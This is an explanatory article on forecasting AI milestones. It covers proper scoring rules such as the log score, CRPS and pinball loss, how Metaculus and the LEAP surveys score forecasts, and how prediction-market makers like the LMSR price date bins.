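Finally, the survey would need to ask about both dates together, with a question such as "If HLMI arrives in 2040, how likely is it that FAOL will have arrived by the end of that year?" Anyone who treats occupations as collections of tasks should answer 100%. Someone who answers 30% understands the milestones differently, so their later date for FAOL needn't contradict their date for HLMI. ESPAI already asks similar conditional questions. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions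 within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

Conditional answers can also test milestones when neither guarantees the other. Suppose a forecaster gives weak AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2030. They give general AI a 70% chance of arriving before 2035 if that happens, and 20% if it doesn't. Together these answers imply

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

for general AI before 2035. If the same person gives 35% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers has to change.

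## How can a date forecast be scored, even before the event happens?

AI hasn't yet reached most of the milestones that surveys ask about, but researchers can already score the part of a CDF that covers years that have passed. Scoring the rest requires later outcomes, whereas checking coherence requires only the forecast.

### Why some scores encourage dishonest forecasts

The simplest scoring rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why this fails. If a forecaster knows that a fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on six, reporting 17% earns an average score of 0.72, but reporting 5% earns 0.80. The forecaster therefore scores better by reporting a probability they don't believe.

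Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a date forecast, the outcome is the date bin in which the event falls. The score is zero if the forecaster gave that bin a probability of 1, and negative otherwise.

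The proof that the log score is proper takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the bins have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, but reports q₁, q₂ and so on. The expected score is Σ p ln q, while honesty would earn Σ p ln p. The expected gain from misreporting is the difference between them, Σ p ln(q/p). For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, so

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

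The two sides are equal only if every q equals its p, so any other report has a lower expected score.

The last step requires the reported probabilities to sum to one, so organisers can apply this rule to bins only if they enforce that constraint. Otherwise, a forecaster could write 100% in every bin and get a perfect score whatever happened. The log score also penalises overconfidence severely. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong, and giving 0% to something that happens brings an infinite penalty. The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated market maker, is built from the same score.

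### Credit for near misses

The log score depends only on the bin that contained the event. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2030, and two forecasters had divided their probability like this:

| Forecast | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Far | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

Both forecasts gave 2030 a 20% chance, so both get a log score of ln 0.2 = −1.61. But most people would prefer the near forecast, which put all its probability within a year of 2030.

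The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes that distance into account. It compares the forecaster's CDF with a step S(t), which is 0 before the event's actual date and 1 after it:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − S(t))² dt

For each date t, the cumulative question is "will it happen before t?" F(t) is the forecaster's probability that it will, and S(t) is the correct answer in hindsight, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The squared difference between F(t) and S(t) is the Brier score for that question. The CRPS is the integral of these Brier scores over all dates. If the questions are a year apart, the integral becomes an ordinary sum.

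The Brier score is proper, because someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q = p. A sum of proper scores is also proper, since honesty gives the best expected result on each part. (For Brier scores there is a stronger result, that some coherent forecast always outscores an incoherent one.)

In the example, the near forecast's CDF is wrong by 0.4 at the end of 2029 and 2030, so its ranked score, where lower is better, is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. The far forecast's CDF is wrong by 0.4 at the end of each of the six years from 2027 to 2032, so its score is 6 × 0.16 = 0.96.

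The fixed-probabilities framing produces quantiles, which have their own proper scoring rule, the pinball loss. If a forecaster gives the date x for probability τ, and the event happens at T, the loss is

τ(T − x) if the event comes after x, or (1 − τ)(x − T) if it comes before

For a 90% date, the pinball loss grows by 0.9 for each year the event is late and by 0.1 for each year it is early. Moving x one day later adds 1 − τ of a day to the loss if the event has already happened by x, and subtracts τ of a day if it hasn't. These effects balance when F(x) = τ, so the best answer is the forecaster's true quantile. Averaging the pinball loss over all probabilities from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the CRPS, so answers from the two framings can be scored on the same scale.

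To the nearest year, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 2029, 2030 and 2031 for the near forecast, and 2027, 2030 and 2033 for the far one.

| Rule | Near | Far | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −1.61 | −1.61 | Higher |
| Ranked score | 0.32 | 0.96 | Lower |
| Pinball loss, three quantiles added | 0.2 | 0.6 | Lower |

The rules can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. If the far forecaster had given 25% to 2030 and 37.5% to each outer year, their log score would have been −1.39, better than the near forecaster's −1.61. Their ranked score would still have been much worse, at 0.84 against 0.32. Neither rule gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, but the log score depends only on the probability given to the year the event happens, while the ranked score also gives credit for probability on nearby years.

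For AI milestones, near misses usually deserve credit, because the exact date may depend on when somebody runs a test or publishes a result. But the ranked score needs a final date. If a forecaster gives "never" a 2% chance and the event happens, their CDF stays 0.02 short of the correct answer forever, so the total error is infinite without a final date.

### How Metaculus scores dates

Metaculus uses a version of the log score for date questions. A smooth curve gives zero probability to any exact instant, so the score is ln f(T), where f is the forecast's density (the slope of its CDF) and T is the date the event happened. Metaculus adds a flat layer of 0.01 to every forecast's density to prevent infinite penalties. It also caps the density at about 35, compared with about 1 for a flat forecast across the whole range.

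The site converts this into two scores that are easier to read. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one, and for continuous questions it runs from −230 to +183. The lower limit is 100 × ½ ln 0.01. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, so the Peer scores for a question always add up to zero. Neither score gives credit for a near miss as such, but this matters less with smooth curves, since a curve that peaks in March will usually still be high in June.

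Every date question has a range, and forecasters can place probability outside it, but only as a total for each side. If the event falls outside the range, Metaculus therefore scores the total for that side as if it were a forecast on a yes-or-no question.

How a question scores dates outside its range can matter a lot for AI forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. An AI must solve one independently, and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the question's 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, but they put 26.5% on dates before its range began in January 2030 and 7.3% on dates after it ended in January 2070. Their combined forecast would get the same log score, ln 0.265 = −1.33,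 whether the proof was published in 2027 or in late 2029. The score therefore can't distinguish people who expected 2027 from people who expected late 2029, even though the range was supposed to cover the plausible dates.

Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question is open, and a forecast stands until its owner changes it. This creates a problem for milestones, because success can end a question early. Suppose a two-year question concerns a milestone that will come at the end of the first year or not at all, and a forecaster gives it a 20% chance. If the site averaged only over the time before the question resolved, the first-year forecast q would count fully after a success but only half after a failure. The forecaster would want to maximise

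0.2 ln q + 0.8 × ½ ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 33%, not 20%. Metaculus prevents this by counting the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a run of zeros. The first-year forecast then has half the weight either way, and 20% is again the best answer. The cost is that people who correctly predicted an early success can receive surprisingly small scores.

### Scoring a forecast while everyone is still waiting

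If c years have passed without the event, its date is right-censored, because all anyone knows is that it is later than c. The log score is then

ln(1 − F(c))

This is the ordinary log score with all later dates, and "never", merged into one bin, so it is still proper. For the ranked score, the integral stops at c. The event had not happened by any date up to c, so the score is ∫ F(t)² dt from 0 to c.

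ESPAI's two framings gave median HLMI dates 17 and 34 years away in 2023. Suppose each came from a forecaster with a constant hazard rate, which would be about 4% a year for the first and 2% for the second. After ten years without HLMI, their scores would be:

| | Median of 17 years | Median of 34 years |
|---|---|---|
| Log score after 10 years | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Ranked score after 10 years | 0.41 | 0.12 |
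| Log score if HLMI comes in year 11 | −3.63 | −4.11 |

After a decade without HLMI, the later forecast has a slightly higher log score than the earlier one. Someone who began by thinking the two curves equally plausible should now give the later one only a 55% chance of being the better description. If HLMI arrived the following year, the earlier forecast would have the higher score. Each year without HLMI adds ln(1 − hazard) to a forecast's log score and the year it arrives adds ln(hazard), so the arrival can outweigh many years without it.

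Scores should include forecasts whose events haven't happened yet. If a researcher scored only the milestones that AI had reached by 2026, every event would have come early, and people who always predict early dates would look like the best forecasters. Censored scores avoid this by penalizing those people for predicting early dates for milestones that AI still hasn't reached.

### The Millennium Prize question

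LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. They answered in August and September 2025, when mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. The median probabilities were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, the middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 81%.

Two solutions followed in autumn 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians showed that the equations can sometimes "blow up". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines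 long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

That may not be enough to settle LEAP's three questions as "yes", because the resolution terms are stricter. Under Murphy and colleagues' terms, the answer is "no" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes, that a solution has been found by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI help. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

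The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) allows a prize only if a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. A special committee then examines the solution. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the first problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but defended the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically solved but still "active" at the institute.

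Some forecasters had anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, gave 2%, 40% and 80%. His 2% for 2027 mainly reflected the two-year wait, not the mathematics, since recognition by the end of 2027 would have required a published solution by the end of 2025. The one prize already awarded, for the Poincaré conjecture, came about seven years after the proof.

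The scores therefore depend on what counts as the event. In the table, the log score uses four bins formed from the three cumulative answers, and the ranked score is the sum of the three Brier scores. The experts' medians count as one forecast.

| Event | Period | Experts, log | Mayland, log | Experts, ranked | Mayland, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof itself | By end of 2027 | −2.30 | −3.91 | 1.61 | 1.36 |
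| Fairly prompt recognition | 2028–2030 | −2.30 | −0.97 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Recognition as slow as for Poincaré | 2031–2040 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

If the proof itself is the event, the experts do better on the log score, because they gave 10% to the right period and Mayland gave it 2%. But Mayland does better on the ranked score, because Mayland's probabilities for 2030 and 2040 were both closer to 100%. If recognition is the event and comes between 2028 and 2030, Mayland does much better on both scores.

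LEAP's terms don't mention a prize, so someone could argue that the December update is already a credible report that a solution exists. It is safer to read the question as requiring recognition under the institute's own rules, because the update describes a "required state of rigorous human understanding" that is still to be reached. On that reading, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", unless the institute uses its power to change its rules.

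The low median for 2027 is therefore poor evidence that experts underestimated AI. Many who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, while many who gave high ones cited a prediction by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a solution was about a year away. The first group was forecasting when the institute would formally recognize a solution, and the second was forecasting when one would be found. Mayland warned in the interview that a badly defined question can lead 100 people to forecast "100 different questions".

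Metaculus gives a better idea of how surprising the proof was. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. If 2035 was the median, its pinball loss is a little over four years. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

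### Scoring people against each other

Some questions won't have an answer for decades, and a forecaster has little reason to work hard for a score that arrives in 2070. One alternative is to ask people to predict what other forecasters will say. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters try to match the median answer of another skilled group. If both groups are competent and look for the same evidence, each person's best guess about the other group should be close to their best guess about the truth. In 2017, Jens Witkowski and colleagues suggested a related method that scores each forecast against an estimate built from other people's forecasts.

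These methods have a weakness that is easy to see with a squared-error score. If m is the other group's answer, a forecaster who reports q expects a loss of

(q − E[m])² + Var(m)

A forecaster's best report is E[m], the answer they expect the others to give. It matches their own belief only if they expect the others to agree with them on average. Someone who gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030, but expects the others to say 20%, should report 20%.

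Reciprocal scoring discourages the forecasts that are most valuable when the whole group is wrong. In early November 2026, someone who knew how close Alpöge and Claude were to a proof would have scored very badly against a consensus of 2035. The method is more useful when no one has private information and the main problem is getting people to think carefully.

LEAP sometimes uses a later panel's opinion as the outcome instead. This method, called intersubjective resolution, suits questions too vague for a factual test, such as how fast AI has progressed overall. It also led to a mistake in LEAP's first report.

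### The LEAP scenario dispute

LEAP's first survey described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In "moderate progress", it is an effective collaborator, and in "rapid progress", it matches or beats the best people at most things, including writing prize-winning novels. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match, and planned to survey the panel in December 2030 to find out.

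When the report appeared on 10 November 2025, it presented the answers as probabilities. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum also presented the answers as probabilities.

A few days later, the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) initially objected mainly that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, and that respondents had no option for anything slower. Seeing such an ambitious minimum might push their answers towards faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author agreed to add the "best matching" qualification to the results.

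The critic also pointed to an earlier survey by the institute in which the wording greatly changed the answers. People gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for a "1 in X" chance with examples such as being struck by lightning. The report's author considered this a problem with measuring very small probabilities, and not good evidence about the scenario question.

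On 20 November the critic added a separate and ultimately decisive objection that a predicted share of panellists isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. The critic also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all the experts will agree by then, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should apparently answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

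Whether that is the right answer depends on the scoring rule. Under absolute error, the best report is the median of the possible shares, which is 100% for the first person. Under squared error, the best report is the average share, which is 51%, the same as that person's probability. LEAP told respondents only that its metric would encourage truthful answers, so they couldn't tell which number to give.

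Even an average share equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous, as volcanologists would be. A panel judging AI progress will probably split. Suppose a respondent expects 60% of panellists to choose "rapid" if that scenario really is the closest match, and 20% to choose it if it isn't. An answer of 23% then implies that the respondent gives the rapid scenario a probability p for which

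0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23

so p is only 7.5%. With shares of 90% and 5% instead, the same answer would imply 21%. LEAP didn't ask for these shares, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the published data.

The report's author initially defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that intersubjective resolution relies on the wisdom of crowds. By 2 December the Forecasting Research Institute had reworded the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its forum announcement in the same way. The critic credited another forum member, titotal, with persuading the institute, and titotal published a full explanation of the error on 6 December.

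The correction was right, and the problem is avoidable. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI also relied on a future panel, but it asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree. That question has a yes-or-no outcome, so the answer is a real probability that an ordinary proper scoring rule can score.

### What short-term scores have shown

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast where AI would be by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

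| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

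The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and the large errors were usually underestimates. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based in part on August data, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low.

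These comparisons test only the middle of the group's forecasts and can't show whether anyone's range was too narrow. The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas. OpenAI later dropped one area and raised its ratings in the other three, to which the median forecasts had given 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are far too few to judge forecasters by, but the results don't suggest much skill.

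The survey is most informative about distant dates when it compares groups. The half of respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the other half, but the two groups scored about equally well. The group with later HLMI dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. A year of results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's HLMI dates to the other's.

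Better data on benchmarks might not change that. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. If both expect the same benchmark scores next year, those scores can't show which of them is right.

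The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a slightly longer test. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and subject experts about dates from 2024 to 2100, and by 2025 its organisers could score the nearest ones. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Their log scores for that question are −3.8 and −2.5. Across all the resolved questions, including those on subjects other than AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100.

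It isn't even clear how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts extend further into the future. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, which uses data from the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, found that forecasts on the same question became more accurate as the resolution approached. But questions that took longer to resolve weren't clearly harder on either site. That could be because people tend to ask long-range questions only when the answer seems fairly predictable, which is hardly true of HLMI. Neither site has existed long enough to resolve a forecast made 30 years ahead.

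## How do prediction markets let people bet on dates?

A prediction market can offer a date question as a set of deadlines, a set of date bins or a continuous timeline. Deadlines are the easiest to understand, but traders usually have to keep the prices of different deadlines consistent with each other. Bins and timelines can use a pricing formula that prevents contradictory prices, at a cost to whoever funds the market.

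| Format | Later deadlines never cheaper | Periods sum to 100% | One price per deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate yes/no market for each deadline | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced |
| Independent answers on one page | Not enforced | Not enforced | Enforced on that page |
| Bins that must sum to 100% | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced in that market |
| Continuous range with one market maker | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced in that market |

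Even the enforced rules apply only inside a single market. Two bin markets on the same milestone can still disagree with each other.

### Deadlines with separate prices

Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money sites, match buyers with sellers through order books, which list the prices people are offering. A row of AI release deadlines consists of separate yes/no contracts, so only trading links the price of "before July" to the price of "before October". The sites can also offer ranges that don't overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a $686,000 Polymarket question about how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week, with "140 - 164 times" in the lead, and date bins could use the same format. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, so AI questions share the remainder with all other topics.

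Order books work badly for questions that few people follow, because someone who wants to buy "before 2035" has to find a seller. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) adds that one trader's gain in such a market is another's loss, so a careful trader should suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knows something the trader doesn't. An automated market maker avoids both problems because it always quotes a price and can lose money, and its losses pay traders for their information.

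Manifold uses an automated market maker, and *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) explains that traders can also leave limit orders, which wait until another order fills them. Any user can open a question, which is why a subject as narrow as ARC-AGI-3 could have a market with only 26 traders.

The creator of a yes/no question on Manifold chooses its opening probability. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), the pricing formula has a parameter that lets a question open at a probability other than 50% without wasting shares. When one page has several independent answers, however, each new answer has started at 50%. If the answers are "before 2028", "before 2029" and "before 2030", these opening prices imply a 50% chance that the milestone arrives before 2028, no chance that it arrives in 2028 or 2029, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. Traders then have to correct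 each price separately.

Deadline contracts let people bet on the period between two deadlines. Someone who expects a milestone in 2028 can buy "before 2029" and sell "before 2028". Together they pay only if it happens in 2028. At prices of 57% and 21.5%, the pair costs 35.5 cents per dollar of payout. But expressing this one belief takes two trades, and each moves a different price.

### One formula for all the bins

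Economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) prices a set of mutually exclusive bins together. Chen and Pennock called it the de facto standard for automated market makers in 2010, when Yahoo and Microsoft were both using it. In *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, Berg and Proebsting derived the trading formulas and reported running many such markets at Microsoft.

Each share pays 1 unit if the date falls in its bin and nothing otherwise. If traders hold qᵢ shares of bin i, the total they have paid is tracked by a cost function, and the price of each bin is its slope:

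C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q_N/b))

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q_N/b))

A trader pays the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The larger the liquidity parameter b, the less a trade of a given size moves the prices.

Suppose a market has four bins and b is 100. Nobody has traded yet, so every q is zero, every price is 25%, and C is 100 ln 4 = 138.63. A trader now buys 50 shares of the 2028 bin. The new value of C is

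100 ln(3 + e^0.5) = 153.66

so the trade costs 15.03. The prices change as follows:

| Bin | Price before | Price after | Cumulative before | Cumulative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 21.5% | 25% | 21.5% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35.5% | 50% | 57.0% |
| 2029 | 25% | 21.5% | 75% | 78.5% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 25% | 21.5% | – | – |

The average price was about 30 cents a share, between the starting price of 25 and the final price of 35.5. The trader gains 34.97 if the event happens in 2028 and loses 15.03 if it doesn't. A trader who thinks 2028 has a 35.5% chance should stop here, because the next share would cost more than they think it is worth.

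These payoffs are the log score from ordinary forecasting contests, multiplied by b. Raising the right bin from 25% to 35.5% earns 100 ln(0.355/0.25), and lowering it from 25% to 21.5% costs 100 ln(0.25/0.215). With unrounded prices, these amounts are 34.97 and 15.03. Chen and Pennock describe the LMSR as a scoring rule that people share by taking turns. Each trader replaces the current forecast, receives the score of the new one and pays the score of the old one. The log score is proper, so someone who trades only once does best by moving the prices to match their beliefs. Someone who plans to trade again may prefer to mislead others first and profit from correcting them later.

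The formula also keeps the cumulative prices consistent, whatever anyone buys or sells. The chance of the event happening by the end of bin k is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k. Moving the deadline to the end of the next bin adds p_(k+1), which is always above zero because it is one positive number divided by another, so the cumulative price rises with every later deadline. The prices of all the bins sum to one because their shared denominator is the sum of their numerators.

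The same market can sell deadlines directly. "Before 2029" is a bundle of the 2027 and 2028 bins, and 50 shares of it would have cost 28.09 at the opening prices. That purchase would have raised "before 2028" from 25% to 31.1%, "before 2029" from 50% to 62.2%, and "before 2030" from 75% to 81.1%. A single trade updates the whole curve, whereas it would change only one probability if each deadline were traded independently.

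Manifold reaches a similar result with a separate market for each answer. When a question's creator chooses answers that must sum to 100%, the site automatically trades between these markets to maintain that total. A commenter on the LessWrong post *designing prediction markets* at first disliked this automatic arbitrage, but later judged it "superior in every regard" to one shared pool. Without it, prices can start far from coherent. The five answers to Manifold's FrontierMath question, for example, started at a total of 250%.

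An LMSR market with equal opening prices gives each of its N date bins a probability of 1/N. This opening forecast is coherent, but it may not be sensible, because it depends entirely on how the sponsor divided the dates. Traders who show partition dependence may not move prices far enough from it.

### Why finer bins cost more

The sponsor of an LMSR market loses the most when traders push the correct bin all the way to 100%. Taken together, they have then raised its price from 1/N to 1, and by the log-score formula they earn

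b ln(1 / (1/N)) = b ln N

When b is 100, the largest possible loss is 138.6 for four bins, 230.3 for ten and 590.0 for 365. Splitting every bin in two always adds 69.3.

A sponsor with a fixed budget can offer finer bins only by lowering b. If the sponsor of the four-bin market kept the 138.6 budget but offered 365 days, b would fall to 23.5. A purchase of 50 shares covering a quarter of those days would then move their combined price from 25% to 74%, rather than to 35.5% as in the four-bin market, so one modest bet could dominate the forecast. Chen and Pennock write that choosing b is "more art than science", since it requires guessing how much people will trade before trading starts.

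Opening with unequal prices can save the sponsor money if the sponsor's guess is good, but it raises the maximum loss. If the sponsor gives a bin a 1% chance and the event falls in that bin, the loss can reach 100 ln 100 = 460.5.

Independent deadlines cost even more for the protection they give. Suppose a sponsor runs six deadlines as separate LMSR markets, each with two outcomes and b at 100. The maximum loss is 6 × 69.3 = 415.9, compared with 194.6 for a single market with the seven corresponding bins. A bet on any one deadline would move its price by the same amount in both cases, but only the bin market would keep the deadlines' probabilities in order. Manifold doesn't use this exact formula, so its costs differ, but each of its independent answers also needs its own funds and traders, and an answer that attracts neither can stay near 50% for a long time.

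### A market with 365 possible days

From September 2008 to August 2009, Carnegie Mellon University ran an LMSR market on which day its new computer science buildings, the Gates and Hillman Centers, would open. Othman and Sandholm (2010) reported in *Automated market-making in the large* that 169 active traders placed almost 40,000 bets on 365 possible days. No earlier prediction market had divided an event into even a tenth as many outcomes.

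*The Gates Hillman prediction market* (Othman and Sandholm, 2013) explains why a whole distribution can be more useful than one number. If half the traders in an inflation market expect a very low rate and half expect a very high one, the average is a rate nobody expects, and a policy designed around it could fail whether inflation turns out low or high. The average can mislead in the same way for an AI milestone if some traders expect it within two years and others don't expect it for thirty.

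Few people would fill in 365 probabilities, so Othman and Sandholm built an interface for betting on spans of time. A trader chose a start date and an end date, and the market maker quoted a price for that span. Someone who had heard that the move would happen in the summer could bet on the whole summer, and someone who had seen a schedule could bet on one week. The market maker converted every bet into shares of individual days, so bets on overlapping spans all contributed to a single probability distribution.

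The doctoral thesis *Automated Market Making* (2012) reports that the market successfully predicted the opening date, and Stone (2012), in *Research Corner*, says it converged on the correct date as the opening approached. This is encouraging, but it was only one building, and forecasting an opening shortly beforehand is much easier than forecasting it a year ahead. Othman and Sandholm found that prices both reacted to official announcements and anticipated them, so some traders seem to have had good information before the university published it.

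The price curve was less impressive. Othman and Sandholm called its main flaw "spikiness": single days could have much higher prices than the days around them. The LMSR formula makes such spikes cheap. In a market with 365 equally priced days and b set to 100, buying 300 shares of one Tuesday costs only 5.10 and raises its price from 0.27% to 5.2%. Monday and Wednesday fall to 0.26%, the same as a day six months away, because the formula ignores the order of the days.

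Some spikes may be justified, since a university is more likely to open a building on a Monday than on a Sunday. But a curve on which Tuesday is 20 times as likely as Wednesday usually reflects one person's bet, even though it passes every test of coherence. For AI milestones, the total probability over a month or a quarter would be more trustworthy than the price of any single day, because spikes matter less in a sum.

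The market also revealed a problem with keeping b constant. A bet of 50 shares moves an LMSR price just as far after 40,000 trades as it did after ten, although a forecast based on more trading should be harder to shift. Othman and colleagues designed a version in which b grows as people trade. Chen and Pennock note that its prices can sum to more than one, as if the market maker charged a small fee on each trade, so readers have to divide each price by the total to get probabilities. The University of Texas at Austin later used such a version for a market on the opening of its own Gates building.

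### Bets on any range of dates

Bins limit what traders can express. Gao, Chen and Pennock's *Betting on the Real Line* gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which divided future printer sales into about ten ranges. If a market on an AI milestone has one bin per year, a trader who learns that a laboratory plans a launch between March and May can only bet on the whole year.

Making the bins smaller doesn't solve this, because b ln N grows without limit as the number of bins increases. Gao and Chen prove a more general result in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Continuous-Outcome Market Makers*. If shares pay 1 or 0, traders can choose any range, and the cost of a fixed number of shares approaches zero as the range narrows, then a market maker must either risk an unlimited loss or let its prices stop responding to trades. The loss can be unlimited because someone who knows the exact answer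 could buy a huge number of shares in a tiny range around it for almost nothing.

Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, offer two ways to accept bets on arbitrary ranges. Their log-time LMSR gives the same prices as an ordinary LMSR but computes them much faster. It stores totals for long periods, then for shorter periods within them, and so on down to the dates that traders have used. To price "before 10 May", it adds a few of these totals instead of every earlier day. With about half a million possible outcomes, this takes roughly 20 steps. Nobody has to choose the bins in advance, but the sponsor's maximum loss still grows as the bets become more precise.

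Their multi-resolution market maker also limits the loss. It runs several LMSR markets at once, the first dividing the timeline into halves, the next into quarters, then eighths, each with its own b. Without correction, their prices would disagree. In one of Dudík and colleagues' examples, the first half of the range is priced at 50% in the coarse market, while its two quarters add up to 60% in the finer one. The market maker buys the half and sells the quarters until the prices agree, in this case at about 55%, so traders never see inconsistent prices. It passes the profit from these trades to the person whose bet caused the mismatch.

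The loss stays limited if b shrinks quickly enough at the finer levels. Suppose b is 50 for halves, 25 for quarters, 12.5 for eighths, and so on. The maximum losses are then 50 ln 2, 25 ln 4, 12.5 ln 8, and so on, which sum to 138.6. A sponsor could offer bets down to the second for the same maximum loss as the four-bin market.

This doesn't contradict Gao and Chen's theorem, because tiny ranges don't become almost free. If someone buys 1,000 shares of the second in which the event happens, they receive 1,000. Their profit can't exceed 138.6, so they must have paid at least 861.4, even though the first share cost next to nothing. This design allows very precise bets, but they quickly become expensive.

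Dudík and colleagues tested the multi-resolution design with simulated traders. One version split its budget between a market with 16 ranges and one with 256. Its prices for the 16 ranges settled almost as fast as those of an LMSR with only those ranges, and its prices for the 256 ranges did about as well as those of an LMSR with all 256. The researchers report no trial with real people, who might trade less sensibly than the simulated traders.

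*Distribution Markets*, a proposal from the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, has traders bet by changing the market's entire probability curve. Its opening example is the release date of GPT-5. The market maker tracks the total traders would receive for each possible release date, and the curve of those payouts has the same shape as the market's forecast.

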